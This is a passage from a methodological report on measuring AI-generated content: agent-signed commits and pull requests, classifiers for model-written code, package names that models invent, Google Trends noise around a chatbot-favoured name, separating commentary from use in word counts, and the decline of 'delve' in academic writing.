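| *Comprehension Audits* | April to June 2026 | pull requests in 1,152 repositories | 16.8% |
| *Comprehension Audits* | April to June 2026 | lines of code in those pull requests | 22.5% |
| Robbes and colleagues | end of May 2026 | established, active GitHub projects | 31.6% to 38.2% |
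| Amplifying | October 2026 | public pull requests in 32 programming languages | 30.1% |
| Amplifying | late November 2026 | 1,990 recent public pull requests | 17.8% |

Public commits signed by Claude Code rose from 180,000 of 27.7 million in a week of September 2025 to 2.6 million of 57.8 million in the week in March. That increase accounts for about 8% of the growth in all public commits. Some of the remaining growth may be unsigned AI work. But scripts that save data every few minutes also produce commits, and more of these scripts would lower the AI share even if programmers relied on agents as much as before.

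Amplifying's two figures differ by much more than the sampling error, which is less than two percentage points for a sample of 1,990. One possible reason is that the October count covers only 32 languages, while the November sample includes pull requests to repositories that contain little code.

Robbes and colleagues estimate that between 22.2% and 28.7% of projects use agents, a range that allows for projects that hide their use. In February 2026, they found agent files, or ignore lists naming such files, in 12.1% of 128,018 projects. They found marked commits or pull requests in 11.5% of the others, which brings the total to 22.2%. Only 61% of the projects with evidence from files also had marked commits. If projects that use agents but have no such files lack marks just as often, the 11.5% becomes 18.9% and the total 28.7%. This calculation treats every project with agent files as a current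 user, so the upper figure is too high if many of those projects have abandoned their agents.

In *Agentic Very Much!* (2026), the same group looked at newer projects. Among projects created after August 2025, 72% to 76% showed signs of agent use by April 2026, compared with 26% to 33% of older ones. The sample included only projects with at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. A project only a few months old reaches those thresholds more easily with an agent, so the share for all new projects is probably lower.

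### Why counts of the same tools disagree

Counting commits and counting pull requests can rank coding agents in opposite orders. Khosravani and Mockus compared their commit counts with a separate collection of pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Codex had 814,522 pull requests in that collection but 843 commits in their data, while Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. Over the same months, the pull-request collection missed 79% of the repositories in which they had found Claude Code commits.

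The choice between sampling commits and pull requests also affects what agents appear to do. Devin, an agent that leaves marks in both, added features in 45% of its classified pull requests but only 21% of its classified commits. It fixed bugs in 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. The two samples came from different repositories, but the proportions differ enough that a study of either sample alone could misdescribe Devin's work.

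Commits also vary in size. Replit's agent commits after every prompt, whereas Google's Jules averages 1.2 commits per pull request, so counting commits exaggerates Replit's share of finished work. Researchers usually exclude older bots that update dependencies, the outside software a project relies on. In Amplifying's November sample, those bots opened another 7.4% of pull requests.

Copying can inflate the counts too. A fork is a copy of a whole repository, including its history, so counting forks would count one signed commit many times. Robbes and colleagues excluded forks. Khosravani and Mockus merged them using a map from December 2024, which may miss later forks. They also found 888,177 occurrences of Claude configuration files in only 21,078 projects, and one project had 5,820 different versions. The number of projects is the better measure of adoption, although it still includes projects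 whose owners started from a template and never used the agent.

No archive of public code is complete. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) report in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that a GitHub search found about 2.7 million commits with Claude's address in October 2025, three times as many as World of Code contained. For the five months to April 2026, World of Code had 886,122 Claude Code commits, about a third of the number AI Focus reported for a single week of March. World of Code is useful for comparing detection methods but not for estimating how much signed code exists.

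A sudden fall in a count may mean only that the counting method has stopped working. In Amplifying's weekly counts, pull requests from the Copilot agent fell by 99% in four weeks, to 170, and those from Jules fell to nine. Amplifying treats the Copilot decline as real because it counts pull requests from the agent's own account or workflow. But two large companies' agents are unlikely to have nearly disappeared at the same time. It is more plausible that the agents changed how they identify themselves or that the search was faulty. Amplifying had already lost track of Codex in November 2025, when one of its detection methods stopped working.

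Public counts also miss private repositories, where companies keep most of their own code. GitHub Copilot has 4.7 million paying users but only about four million signed public commits, less than one per user. Robbes and colleagues expect more agent use in companies than in open-source projects, partly because employers pay for the tools. They found agent files about 42% more often in the public repositories of 20 large organisations than in projects in general, but this doesn't show how much those organisations use agents in their private repositories.

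### Estimating AI use from the style of code

Models were writing a large share of new code before agents began to sign it. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimate that models generated about 29% of the Python functions (self-contained blocks of code that each perform one task) contributed by US programmers at the end of 2024. Robbes and colleagues dropped 2024 from their study because they found so little agent activity that year.

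Daniotti and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise model-written functions. They took human-written functions from 2018, before capable models existed, and added some from 2022 and 2024 so that the classifier would not mistake newer programming habits for AI. To get model-written functions that performed similar tasks, they had one model describe each human function in English and a second model write a function from the description without seeing the original code.

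In tests on functions outside its training set, the classifier identified 95% of the model-written ones. Given one human-written and one model-written function, it rated the model-written one as more likely to be AI 96% of the time. It was somewhat less accurate on code from newer models and from real conversations with chatbots. Missing such code would make the 29% estimate too low, while mistaking human code for a model's would make it too high. These false alarms distort estimates most where AI use is rare, so the figures for early years and for countries with little AI use are less reliable unless researchers correct for the false alarms.

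The researchers applied the classifier to 5 million functions from 2019 to 2024. The AI-written share of US code rose sharply after the releases of Copilot and ChatGPT. By the end of 2024, the share had reached 23% to 24% in Germany and France and 20% in India, with Russia and China further behind. China's lower figure may partly reflect the use of GitHub data, since many Chinese programmers use its rival Gitee. In the US, people new to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code and the most experienced users for 27%.

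These results are not directly comparable with the 5% of commits that carried a signature in March 2026, because the classifier study covers only Python functions in open-source projects, and a commit can contain many functions or none. Still, the study found far more AI code at an earlier date, which suggests that much model-written code carries no signature. Daniotti and colleagues point out that Microsoft and Amazon have claimed similar shares for their own code, but this is only weak support because companies can define AI-written code differently.

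### Invented package names

Programmers install packages, which are ready-made pieces of software, by name from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. These invented names are the closest equivalent in code to Elara Voss, because they should be almost absent from older code and a researcher can check each one against the registry.

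The best-known study of invented package names, by Spracklen and colleagues (2025), tested 16 models with around 40,000 programming questions and collected more than a million package recommendations, according to the summary in *PackMonitor* (2026). On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, and 21.7% of those recommended by open models. The researchers then reran 500 prompts that had produced invented names, ten times each. The models repeated 43% of the names in all ten runs and 39% in none. Names that recur this reliably can enter many projects independently, and attackers can register them and wait for people to install malicious code.

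The rate at which models invent package names varies greatly. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. One of the smallest invented almost half. These figures are weak evidence about the models that most programmers now use. Python's standard library modules are not in the package registry, so it is easy to count them as invented by mistake. Doing so would have raised the overall rate to 32.3%.

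An unregistered package name doesn't prove that a model invented it. The security company Aikido searched npm for install commands that named unregistered packages and found "styleguidist", among others. The real package react-styleguidist includes a command called styleguidist, so a person could easily have written that name in an install command by mistake.

*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, by Charlie Eriksen of Aikido, traces the name "react-codeshift" to a commit of 17 October 2025 that added 47 model-written "skills", files of instructions for agents, to a public repository. At least two of these files included an instruction to run react-codeshift, which did not exist. The name appears to combine those of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen registered it on 14 January 2026 to keep attackers from doing so. By then, 237 repositories contained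 the command.

All 237 repositories traced to the same source. About 100 were forks that kept the file in its original place, one user had copied it into more than 30 repositories, and someone had translated it into Japanese. The count therefore measures how often people copied one model's error, and many of them may never have noticed the name. By March 2026, an audit on skills.sh described a skill of the same name that used jscodeshift and another real tool instead. Correcting the original file does not correct the copies, so the count could stay high long after the fix.

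Download counts roughly indicate how often anyone followed the instruction. Eriksen's empty package had about 74 downloads on the first day and 12 over the next five days. New packages normally get 60 to 100 downloads from automated scanners and mirrors, then none. He attributes the later downloads to agents running the command. This is plausible, but the counts don't show whether a download came from an agent, a person or a late scanner. In any case, the 237 repositories led to only a handful of attempts to install the package.

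### Code written, released and used

More code doesn't necessarily mean more software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers using public records and Microsoft's data on the developers' use of AI tools. It matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately. As a placebo test, it repeated the analysis with coding tools that don't use AI.

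Tools that complete lines of code increased commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work independently brought it to 180%. The effect was much smaller at later stages:

| Measure | Level after adopting the AI tools, compared with no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
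| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A release is a version of a program that its developers publish for others to use. Demirer and colleagues argue that people still have to review, test and publish the code, so these slower steps soon limit the gains from writing it faster. The 30% increase in releases leaves out independent agents, so the comparison is not quite even. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate these agents' effect because the agents cannot publish releases directly.

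Daniotti and colleagues found a much smaller effect on commits. Going from no AI use to the US average of 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits. Their study ended before most agents came out, and errors in classifying code tend to make the estimated effect too small. The two studies also measure different things. The other study follows developers after they adopt a tool, while Daniotti and colleagues relate changes in the AI share of each developer's code to changes in that developer's output.

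Demirer and colleagues examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge to see whether the extra software reached users. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, less on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps did not reach even a modest audience.

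The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data are consistent with either explanation. They also exclude software that companies write for their own staff, which can be used daily without appearing in an app store.

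## What search data can show

Search statistics show what people look up, rather than what people and models produce in books, papers and code. This makes them one of the few public signs that an artifact has reached an audience. The usual source is Google Trends, a free tool that charts how popular search terms have been since 2004. Its charts are easy to misread, especially for a rare name such as Elias Thorne.

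### How Google Trends makes its numbers

Google Trends doesn't show how many times people searched for a term. As Google explains on its help page, the tool uses a sample of searches, which Silk (2025), in *Bondi attacker search data is static, not a conspiracy*, puts at about 10% of the total. Google then makes two divisions:

share = sampled searches for the term ÷ all sampled searches in that place and period

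score = 100 × share ÷ highest share in the chart

The highest point in a chart of one term is always 100, whether it represents ten searches or ten million. A term's score can rise even when the number of searches for it stays the same, if people search less for other things.

Google shows a 0 if too few people searched for a term, but it doesn't publish the cut-off. Moon and Barlev (2026), in *Google search data for psychological scientists*, therefore treat zeros as missing data. A tiny share that passes the cut-off appears as "<1".

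Suppose that people in one country make a billion searches a month, and that Google samples a tenth of them and hides any month with fewer than five sampled searches for a term. A rare name might then produce these figures:

| Month | Searches for the name | In the sample | Score alone | Score beside "lighthouse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 30 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| November | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| December | 80 | 8 | 40 | <1 |
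| January | 120 | 12 | 60 | <1 |
| February | 200 | 20 | 100 | <1 |

Searches for the name rose less than sevenfold, and the peak of 100 represents 20 sampled searches, but when charted alone the name seems to go from nothing to enormous popularity. The last column compares it with "lighthouse", assuming that people search for that term 50,000 times a month, and the name never reaches 1. Both charts show the same real rise, but only the comparison with "lighthouse" gives any idea of its size.

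This also happens with much more popular terms. In October 2026, *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* (Cawley, 2026) reported a threefold rise in searches for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. In late November, *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum* (Charles, 2026) reported that people in every US state still searched more for "artificial intelligence".

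### Noise in rare searches

Google draws new samples over time, so the same request can produce a different chart on another day. In the example above, the November sample contains four searches for the name on average. By chance, about 37% of samples would contain five or more, and November would then score roughly 25 or higher instead of 0. In about one download in 15, the peak would be in January instead of February.

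Google also adds small random changes to the data to protect users' privacy, and these are most visible for rare terms. After the attack at Bondi Beach in Australia on 14 December 2025, people shared charts that seemed to show earlier searches for one attacker's name in Israel, Iran and the United States. Google told Silk that such spikes may not reflect any actual searches. The biostatistician Jacques Raubenheimer advised distrusting "everything with a zero trendline and then a sudden spike". In Startup Daily's *How misinterpreting Google Trends data led to Bondi conspiracy theories* (2025), he adds that some searches could have been for other people with the same name, including a Pakistani footballer.

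Moon and Barlev measured how well downloads from six days agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Series without zeros averaged 0.95, and those with up to 10% zeros averaged 0.73. Series with more than half zeros averaged 0.06, which makes them practically useless.

Sampling noise affects published research too. In *When Samples Shape Significance*, Ale, Islam and colleagues (2026) re-examined 24 papers from leading economics journals that had used Google Trends. They downloaded the data again on 40 different days and repeated each analysis with every download. Of the original results, 85% were statistically significant, compared with 55% of the repeated ones. About 9% of the repeated results pointed in the opposite direction. But in 11 papers, every result remained significant in all 40 repetitions.

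Random sampling alone should have made the evidence weaker in about half of cases. It was weaker in 70%, probably because researchers are more likely to publish a result when their one download happens to favour it. The same selection can affect a chart in a blog post, since few people post a chart that shows no change.

### The Elias Thorne series

May's post, published in May 2026, described searches for "Elias Thorne" as flat from 2015 until late 2025, with a peak in early 2026. Hamilton and Mimno's paper, which covers only first names and contains no search data, followed in late May. 404 Media and Dellinger, writing for Gizmodo, both reported the story on 11 June, and *The Strange Case of Elias Thorne* (Prada, 2026) followed on 13 June. Gioia (2026), writing on Substack, was still quoting a report about the name on 31 August.

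This order rules out May's post and the later coverage as causes of the early peak, but not earlier discussion on forums or social media.

The chart has the shape that Raubenheimer warns about, and May's summary on DEV Community doesn't give the region or the number of downloads. Still, the timing is some evidence that the rise is real. A single random spike, equally likely in any month from January 2015 to April 2026, would have about a 3% chance of landing in the last four months. That figure applies to a name chosen in advance. If someone checked 20 names, each with one random spike, they would have a 45% chance of finding at least one that peaked in those months.

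Google's search data can show a flat line even if a few people searched for the name every month, because their searches could fall below its cut-off. A flat line therefore doesn't establish 404 Media's claim that people weren't searching for the name until late 2025. Interest may also have begun before the line first rises.

The peak may also have moved since May ran his search. If the June coverage led to four times as many searches as the busiest earlier month, and total searches stayed the same, a new download would show 100 for June and 25 for the earlier peak. Anyone repeating his search now should end the series before his post appeared, because the coverage could make the rise he described look smaller.

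### Who was searching

By early 2026, people could have come across the name Elias Thorne outside the Kindle books and chatbots' stories. 404 Media found it on ambient music albums, in a YouTube video about an 83-year-old sergeant major, and on a fake news site, which said Thorne was the richest man in Ohio and died with twelve dollars in his pocket. A reader who doubted that story might well search for the name.

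People with different reasons for searching would leave different patterns:

| Possible searchers | Other searches to expect | Timing to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Readers of the books | titles, "author" | after the books go on sale |
| People who met the name in a chatbot's story | "lighthouse keeper", "ChatGPT" | after a model's release, along with its other default names |
| People checking a video or fake news story | "sergeant major", "Ohio" | short bursts as each story spreads |
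| People discussing the name as an AI habit | "AI", "chatbot" | after posts and articles about it |

May describes only the overall series, which cannot separate these groups or show how many people were in them. Some of the searches may not have come from people, because Google filters out most automated searches but acknowledges that a few remain.

More frequent data would show more precisely when people searched. Research described by Technion, an Israeli university, found that people search for Nobel laureates' names mainly on the day of the announcement, and that searches then halve each day, leaving less than 1% of the initial level after a week. If searches for a name stayed high for months, that would suggest people kept coming across it in new places. Google Trends gives only monthly figures for periods longer than five years, so a chart starting in 2015 cannot distinguish one busy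 day from a month of steady interest. Weekly figures are available for up to five years and daily ones for up to 270 days, but shorter intervals contain fewer searches, so more of their values are zero.

### Related queries and page views

Google Trends also lists related queries, which are other searches by people who looked up the term. These can help identify a misleading spike. Moon and Barlev found that British searches related to boredom rose sharply on 5 June 2023. The fastest-rising related query was "ennui wordle", because "ennui" was that day's answer in the word game Wordle. Related queries for an earlier spike, in March 2020, included "bored during lockdown", and surveys also found more boredom at the time. For a rare name, Google may have too little data to list any related queries.

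404 Media reports that searches for "lighthouse keeper" have also risen over the last few years. The rise is weak evidence of a link to chatbots, because people could be looking up real lighthouse keepers after a film or a holiday.

Wikipedia page views offer a partial check. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes daily counts for each article from July 2015 onwards and separates the bots it recognises from other visitors. These are actual numbers of views, so a researcher can see when a rise is only from 3 to 30. The counts could show whether views of the article on lighthouse keepers rose at the same time as the searches. They are less useful for the name itself, because Wikipedia generally requires substantial published coverage before a subject can have its own article. An article on Elias Thorne would probably appear only after the press reports, too late to measure the earlier interest.

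### When the reasons for searching change

The best-known failure of search data is Google Flu Trends, which used 45 search queries to estimate how much influenza was spreading before official reports came out. Its estimates were accurate at first but became less so. Moon and Barlev explain that news of a swine flu outbreak led healthy people to search for symptoms, and the model counted those searches as signs of illness. Google also kept changing its search engine, which can alter what people type even when their health hasn't changed.

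Searches for Elias Thorne have the same two problems. After June 2026, someone who had read the Gizmodo article could type the same words as someone checking the author of a cancer book. Google's autocomplete, which suggests common and trending searches, could also have increased searches for the name once enough people had looked it up.

A more recent problem is that many people ask chatbots instead. *ChatGPT Claims to Have Achieved 20% of Google's Search Volume* (Dellinger, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many searches as Google. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI counts "search-like queries" and it isn't clear whether that includes every time ChatGPT consults the web. But people who come across Elias Thorne in a chatbot's story are especially likely to ask the same chatbot who he is, and Google Trends doesn't record those questions.

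Marsh (2026) points out in *We Need Google Trends for AI* that chatbots have no public equivalent of Google Trends. OpenAI and Anthropic publish data on how people use their models, but they choose what to include and focus on work. Researchers can also search collections of donated conversations, but these are small and unrepresentative. Marsh and his colleagues once got keyword counts from Microsoft for chatbot prompts about the 2024 German state elections. These rose from 2,000–4,000 per state in August to more than 6,000 in September. Similar counts for default names would be very useful, but Microsoft supplied counts for only a few keywords, mostly by month, and had no obligation to supply any.

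### A protocol for a search study

A study of the name could avoid most of these problems by taking the following steps:

1. Fix the search terms, region, dates and definition of a rise before looking at any data. Put the name in quotation marks, since Google Trends otherwise includes any search containing both words. A period from 1 May 2021 to 30 April 2026 would give weekly figures and end before May's post.
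2. Choose control names that no model is known to favour and that were about as rare as "Elias Thorne" before 2025. Twenty would be a reasonable number. Download them with the same settings, along with other default names such as Elara Voss. If several control names also jump in early 2026, the rise in "Elias Thorne" is probably noise or a change at Google.
3. Include the same comparison term in every download. Google Trends accepts five terms at a time, so each download can cover four names, and the shared term puts them all on one scale. It should be only somewhat more common than the names, because a very common word would reduce every name to "<1".
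4. Repeat the downloads on many different days. Ale and colleagues used 40. Report the average and the range, as well as the proportion of zeros. Averaging reduces sampling noise but doesn't recover the searches that Google hides, so a series that is still mostly zeros cannot support a conclusion about when interest began.
5. Save every file with its download date, and a copy of Google's help page. Google sometimes changes old data. Moon and Barlev could no longer find jumps at the start of 2011 that earlier researchers had reported, and on 6 November 2023 they saw strange spikes and dips in nearly every term they checked, which had disappeared when they looked again on later days.
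6. Download a separate series for the months after April 2026, with the same comparison term. This would show how much the press coverage increased searches, without changing the scale of the earlier series.

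## Separating use of an artifact from talk about it

An article about a word or name has to contain it, so press coverage raises the number of texts containing the word as well as the number of searches for it. Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) illustrates the difference with "Jim went to Paris", which uses the name to talk about a person, and "'Jim' has three letters", which mentions it to talk about the name itself. Similarly, a biologist who writes "we delve into the data" uses "delve", while a linguist who writes that "delve" has become more common mentions it.

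The distinction between using a name and mentioning it is close to the one a researcher needs, but not identical. 404 Media wrote that "Elias Thorne might be a clockmaker, a lighthouse keeper, or a librarian", depending on the chatbot. This sentence uses the name to refer to the character, but it is still commentary because it describes him as an AI phenomenon. A baby-name site that explains the origin of Elara mentions the name, but the explanation is commentary only if it brings up AI.

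A program can't find commentary by looking for quotation marks. Newspapers often leave them out. Simon Fraser University's *Use and Mention* cites a press report that printed "The word equality" with no marks around "equality". Other writers use italics, which disappear when software converts a page to plain text. Quotation marks also surround ordinary uses, such as a character's name in dialogue.

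### How commentary gets into the counts

Papers about AI vocabulary contain the words they discuss. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, name "delve", "underscore", "intricate" and "pivotal" in their second sentence, so later counts of these words in astronomy papers will include that paper. The effect on the count is small for words this common. Liberman found a form of "delve" in 0.59% of PubMed citations for 2024, which is more than 5,900 records, and even 100 papers about AI vocabulary would make up less than 2% of them.

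Commentary may distort the results more when researchers count markers that appear together. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* reports that the correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" in biomedical papers rose from 0.03 in 2022 to 0.45 in 2024. A paper that lists the markers contains all of them, so it also raises this correlation. Repeating the calculation without papers that name ChatGPT would show how much such papers raise it.

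For rare phrases and invented names, commentary can make up much of the count. On 18 March 2024, 404 Media's *Scientific Journals Are Publishing Papers With AI-Generated Text* reported 115 results on Google Scholar for the leftover chatbot phrase "As of my last knowledge update". Popular Science followed a day later, according to Information Today's *The emergence of AI-written materials in scholarly articles erodes trust in science*. Inquirer Technology's *AI nonsense in over 100 research papers* then retold the Daily Mail's account of 404 Media's findings and called them "a recent study". Each retelling that quotes the phrase adds a result to a web search for it, and scholarly articles about the problem add to the Google Scholar count.

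Counts of a name can also mix stories that use it with articles about it. Brzozowski and Chung searched Google for "Elara Voss" in March 2026, after Read had published a newsletter titled "Who is Elara Voss?". They don't describe removing articles about the name from their 816 results. Machine-written news summaries are especially confusing, because a detector can correctly flag one as AI text and a researcher can then miscount it as another story about the character.

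### Dates and venues

A researcher should begin by finding out when each marker became widely known. The references in Juzek and Ward's paper on word overuse give a fairly exact date for "delve". They include a social media post of 30 March 2024, an essay from the next day called "Delving into 'delve'" and a Guardian newsletter of 16 April. The date varies by word, and a study of peer reviews had already named "intricate" and "meticulous" in March.

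The period before an artifact is widely discussed is worth analyzing separately, because there is little commentary to remove and few people could be reacting to it. Use of "delve" in arXiv abstracts peaked between January and March 2024, before the word was widely discussed, so articles and jokes about it cannot explain the rise.

Splitting the results by venue helps because commentary collects in news sites, blogs and computer science papers, while shop listings and fiction sites should contain little. It also shows where actual use occurs. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* (Haider, Söderström and colleagues, 2024) found 139 papers containing undeclared leftover chatbot phrases. Only 19 were in indexed journals, and 89 were in journals outside the main indexes. The 47 papers on health and the environment appeared at 102 web addresses, so it is important to remove duplicates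 before counting.

### Filtering out texts about AI

The easiest way to remove commentary is to discard texts that also mention AI. Saad and Ting used a similar filter when they searched astronomy papers for disclosures of language model use. They excluded any paper that named models or AI tools more than eight times, since it was probably about models. Because "Gemini" could also refer to the Gemini telescopes and "Claude" to an astronomer, they accepted these names only alongside a company or version. The search matched none of the roughly 160,000 papers from before 2023, which serves as a placebo test.

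Saad and Ting then read the relevant sentence in all 546 papers that the search had found, and removed 33 papers. In 17 of these, the sentence discussed models as a research subject or quoted editorial guidance, and in 13 the authors said they had not used a model. Saad and Ting also checked 150 random papers that the search had passed over and found no missed cases, so the share of missed cases among the papers the search passed over is probably below 2%.

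A stricter filter that removed every paper mentioning AI would have done more harm, because it would have removed all 392 declarations of model use in the main sample, which were the study's surest cases of such use. Marker words were 2.6 to 6.8 times as common in the papers with these declarations as in papers from before 2020.

Lee filtered words instead of texts, excluding terms such as "chatgpt" and "generative" from his list of English markers so that growth in AI research would not look like a change of style. This keeps declared AI users in the sample, but it also keeps any paper that lists "underscore" as an AI word.

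### Coding a sample by hand

A filter wrongly includes some texts and wrongly excludes others, and researchers can count these errors only by reading some of the texts. Haider and colleagues read all 227 papers their search found and set aside 88 in which chatbot use was legitimate or declared, so the raw count was 63% too high for their purpose. Researchers measuring how much chatbot text gets published would have kept many of the 88, because an author who declares using ChatGPT has still published its output. The coding rules therefore have to follow from the research question, and they are best written before anyone starts reading.

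Two people should code the texts independently. Haider and colleagues instead decided together which papers were deceptive. They report good agreement (a kappa of 0.81) for a later sorting of the papers by subject, but that doesn't measure how often two people working independently would have disagreed about deception.

A language model can code far more texts than people can, but its output needs checking against human coding. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could distinguish hateful or false claims from replies that repeated the claims in order to reject them. GPT-4 misclassified 20% of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 23% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo made this mistake less often, but it missed half of the genuine misinformation. Current models are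 much more capable, and an article about Elias Thorne is probably easier to recognise than a rebuttal of a conspiracy theory, but researchers still need to measure the error rate on their own texts.

### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a search for an invented name finds 1,000 different pages from the year after the name became widely known. Two coders independently read a random 200 of them and class each as commentary or use. They agree that 112 are commentary and 72 are use, and they disagree about the other 16.

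They agree on 92% of pages, but some of that agreement is due to chance. If each coder classes 60% of pages as commentary, they would agree on 52% even if they chose at random. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (92 − 52) ÷ (100 − 52) = 0.83

This is high enough to continue. After discussing the 16 disputed pages, the coders settle on 120 pages of commentary and 80 uses.

estimated uses = 1,000 × 80 ÷ 200 = 400

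standard error = 1,000 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 200 × (1 − 200 ÷ 1,000)) = 31

95% interval = 400 ± 1.96 × 31 = 339 to 461

The factor (1 − 200 ÷ 1,000) narrows the interval because the coders have read a fifth of the pages. The interval covers only sampling error. If all 16 disputed pages were commentary, the estimate would be 360, and if all were uses, it would be 440.

Now suppose the researcher also has a filter that removes pages mentioning AI or chatbots. It removes 620 of the 1,000 pages and keeps 380. The coded sample shows how well it works:

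| | Filter keeps | Filter removes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Commentary | 6 | 114 | 120 |
| Total | 76 | 124 | 200 |

The filter's own count of 380 is close to the right answer, but partly by luck. It contains about 30 pages of commentary and misses about 50 uses. A better estimate combines the filter with the coding by applying the share of uses in each column to all the pages in that group:

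380 × 70 ÷ 76 + 620 × 10 ÷ 124 = 350 + 50 = 400

The estimate is the same, but its interval narrows to 366–434. Nearly all the pages within each group are of one kind, so the estimate depends less on which ones the coders happened to read.

Correcting for commentary can change the conclusion about growth. Suppose the same search found 200 pages from the year before the publicity, and coders read them all and classed 20 as commentary. The raw count then rose fivefold, from 200 to 1,000, but uses rose only by a factor of about 2.2, from 180 to about 400. Those 400 still include real people with that name, machine deposits and human uptake, because the coding removes only commentary.

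### What happened to "delve"

Publicity can also change how people write. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, measured monthly word frequencies in the abstracts of 1.29 million arXiv papers from 2018 to 2024. Use of "delve" began to fall in about April 2024, soon after the posts about it. So did use of words such as "intricate" and "realm", which two studies of AI writing had named in March and April. Use of "significant" and "additionally" kept rising. Geng and Trotta had linked these two words to ChatGPT in their own paper that spring, but it attracted much less attention. By the time of the later study, it had 11 citations, while the other two studies had 87 and 58.

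The researchers conclude that authors had learned to avoid the notorious words while continuing to use models. This would be easy to do. When the researchers told GPT-4o mini not to use four of the words while revising abstracts, it used them less often, though it didn't stop entirely.

Christoph Leiter and colleagues had also proposed that the decline came from OpenAI's release of a new model, GPT-4o, in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline began too early for that. The timing is less decisive than it seems, because the models that Brzozowski and Chung tested include a version of GPT-4 Turbo dated 9 April 2024. The comparison with "significant" is also inconclusive, because that word is much more common than "delve", so readers are less likely to notice it and newer models may have kept favouring it.

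### Avoidance or new models

Later studies have found similar declines without settling the cause. Bekkerman and colleagues consider the 2025 decline in "delve" consistent with both explanations. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), which covers 1.8 million articles, found that marker words declined during 2025 even though the abstracts' sources and average length hardly changed. The study could not separate a change in the tools from a change in how authors used them.

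The best evidence that new models contributed to the decline comes from testing the models themselves. Lee had three models write English abstracts from titles alone and looked for the 33 well-known AI words whose decline he had tracked. At least one of these words appeared in every abstract by EXAONE 3.5, from late 2024, but in only 40% of those by Claude Sonnet 5 and 26% of those by GPT-5.6 Luna, both from 2026. No author had edited the abstracts, so a switch to newer models could have made the words much rarer even if nobody avoided them. However, three models from three companies are a small sample, and EXAONE may differ for reasons other than its age.

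*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examines papers from a large conference on human-computer interaction and also favours new models as the explanation for the decline in marker words. Of 17 marker words, 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024 compared with 2021–2022. By 2026, seven of those 11 were less common than before ChatGPT. New models can push a word below its old level without anyone avoiding it, if they use it less than people did. For example, if people use a word in 1% of papers and the newest models never use it, its frequency drops to 0.5% when those models write half of all papers.

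People do avoid words and punctuation associated with AI, but they seem to do so selectively. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit model-written drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, until they sounded like their own writing. Some participants removed em dashes or the word "dive". The edited texts were still closer in style to the model's writing than to the participants' unaided writing, although participants felt that the edited and unaided texts represented them equally well. Because participants were trying to sound like themselves rather than hide their use of AI, an author worried about an editor's suspicions might remove more.

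Publicity seems to have had little effect on use of the em dash. By June 2025 it was so well known as a sign of AI that Salon published an essay called "AI Can't Have My Em Dash", cited in *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026). According to Czuma, em dashes appeared in 23.5% of medRxiv discussion sections in the third quarter of 2025, a higher share than in the year as a whole. Some of those papers may have been written before the publicity, but use of "delve" began to fall within weeks of similar publicity.

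Several kinds of data could separate the two explanations:

| Data | If authors avoid the word | If models stopped favouring it |
|---|---|---|
| Output of models from each period, with the same prompts | the word stays common | the word becomes rarer |
| Model drafts and the published versions | authors delete the word | few drafts contain it |
| Equally rare AI words that nobody has publicised | they keep rising | many of them fall too |
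| Revisions of papers posted before the publicity | the word disappears from later versions | most authors leave it in |

The last comparison is possible with public data because arXiv keeps earlier versions of its papers. Such a study should compare "delve" with an equally rare word that isn't associated with AI, since authors also change words for ordinary reasons.

On present evidence, writers avoiding marker words probably contributed to the sudden fall in their use in spring 2024, and newer models explain much of the decline since then. To allow for both causes, Saad and Ting measured how common marker words were each quarter in papers that declared using a model. The excess of marker words in AI-assisted papers more than halved between 2023 and 2026, yet they estimate that 54% of astronomy papers from 2025 involved a model. The statistical range is 46% to 62%, and other assumptions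 about how people's own vocabulary would have changed raise the estimate by up to 26 percentage points.

### Jokes, imitation and lost words

The title "Delving into 'delve'" uses the word once and mentions it once. The preprint of Kobak and colleagues' PubMed study was called "Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary", which uses the word in the ordinary way but as a joke about its link with AI. That joke makes the title commentary, although a coder who looked only at grammar would count it as a use.

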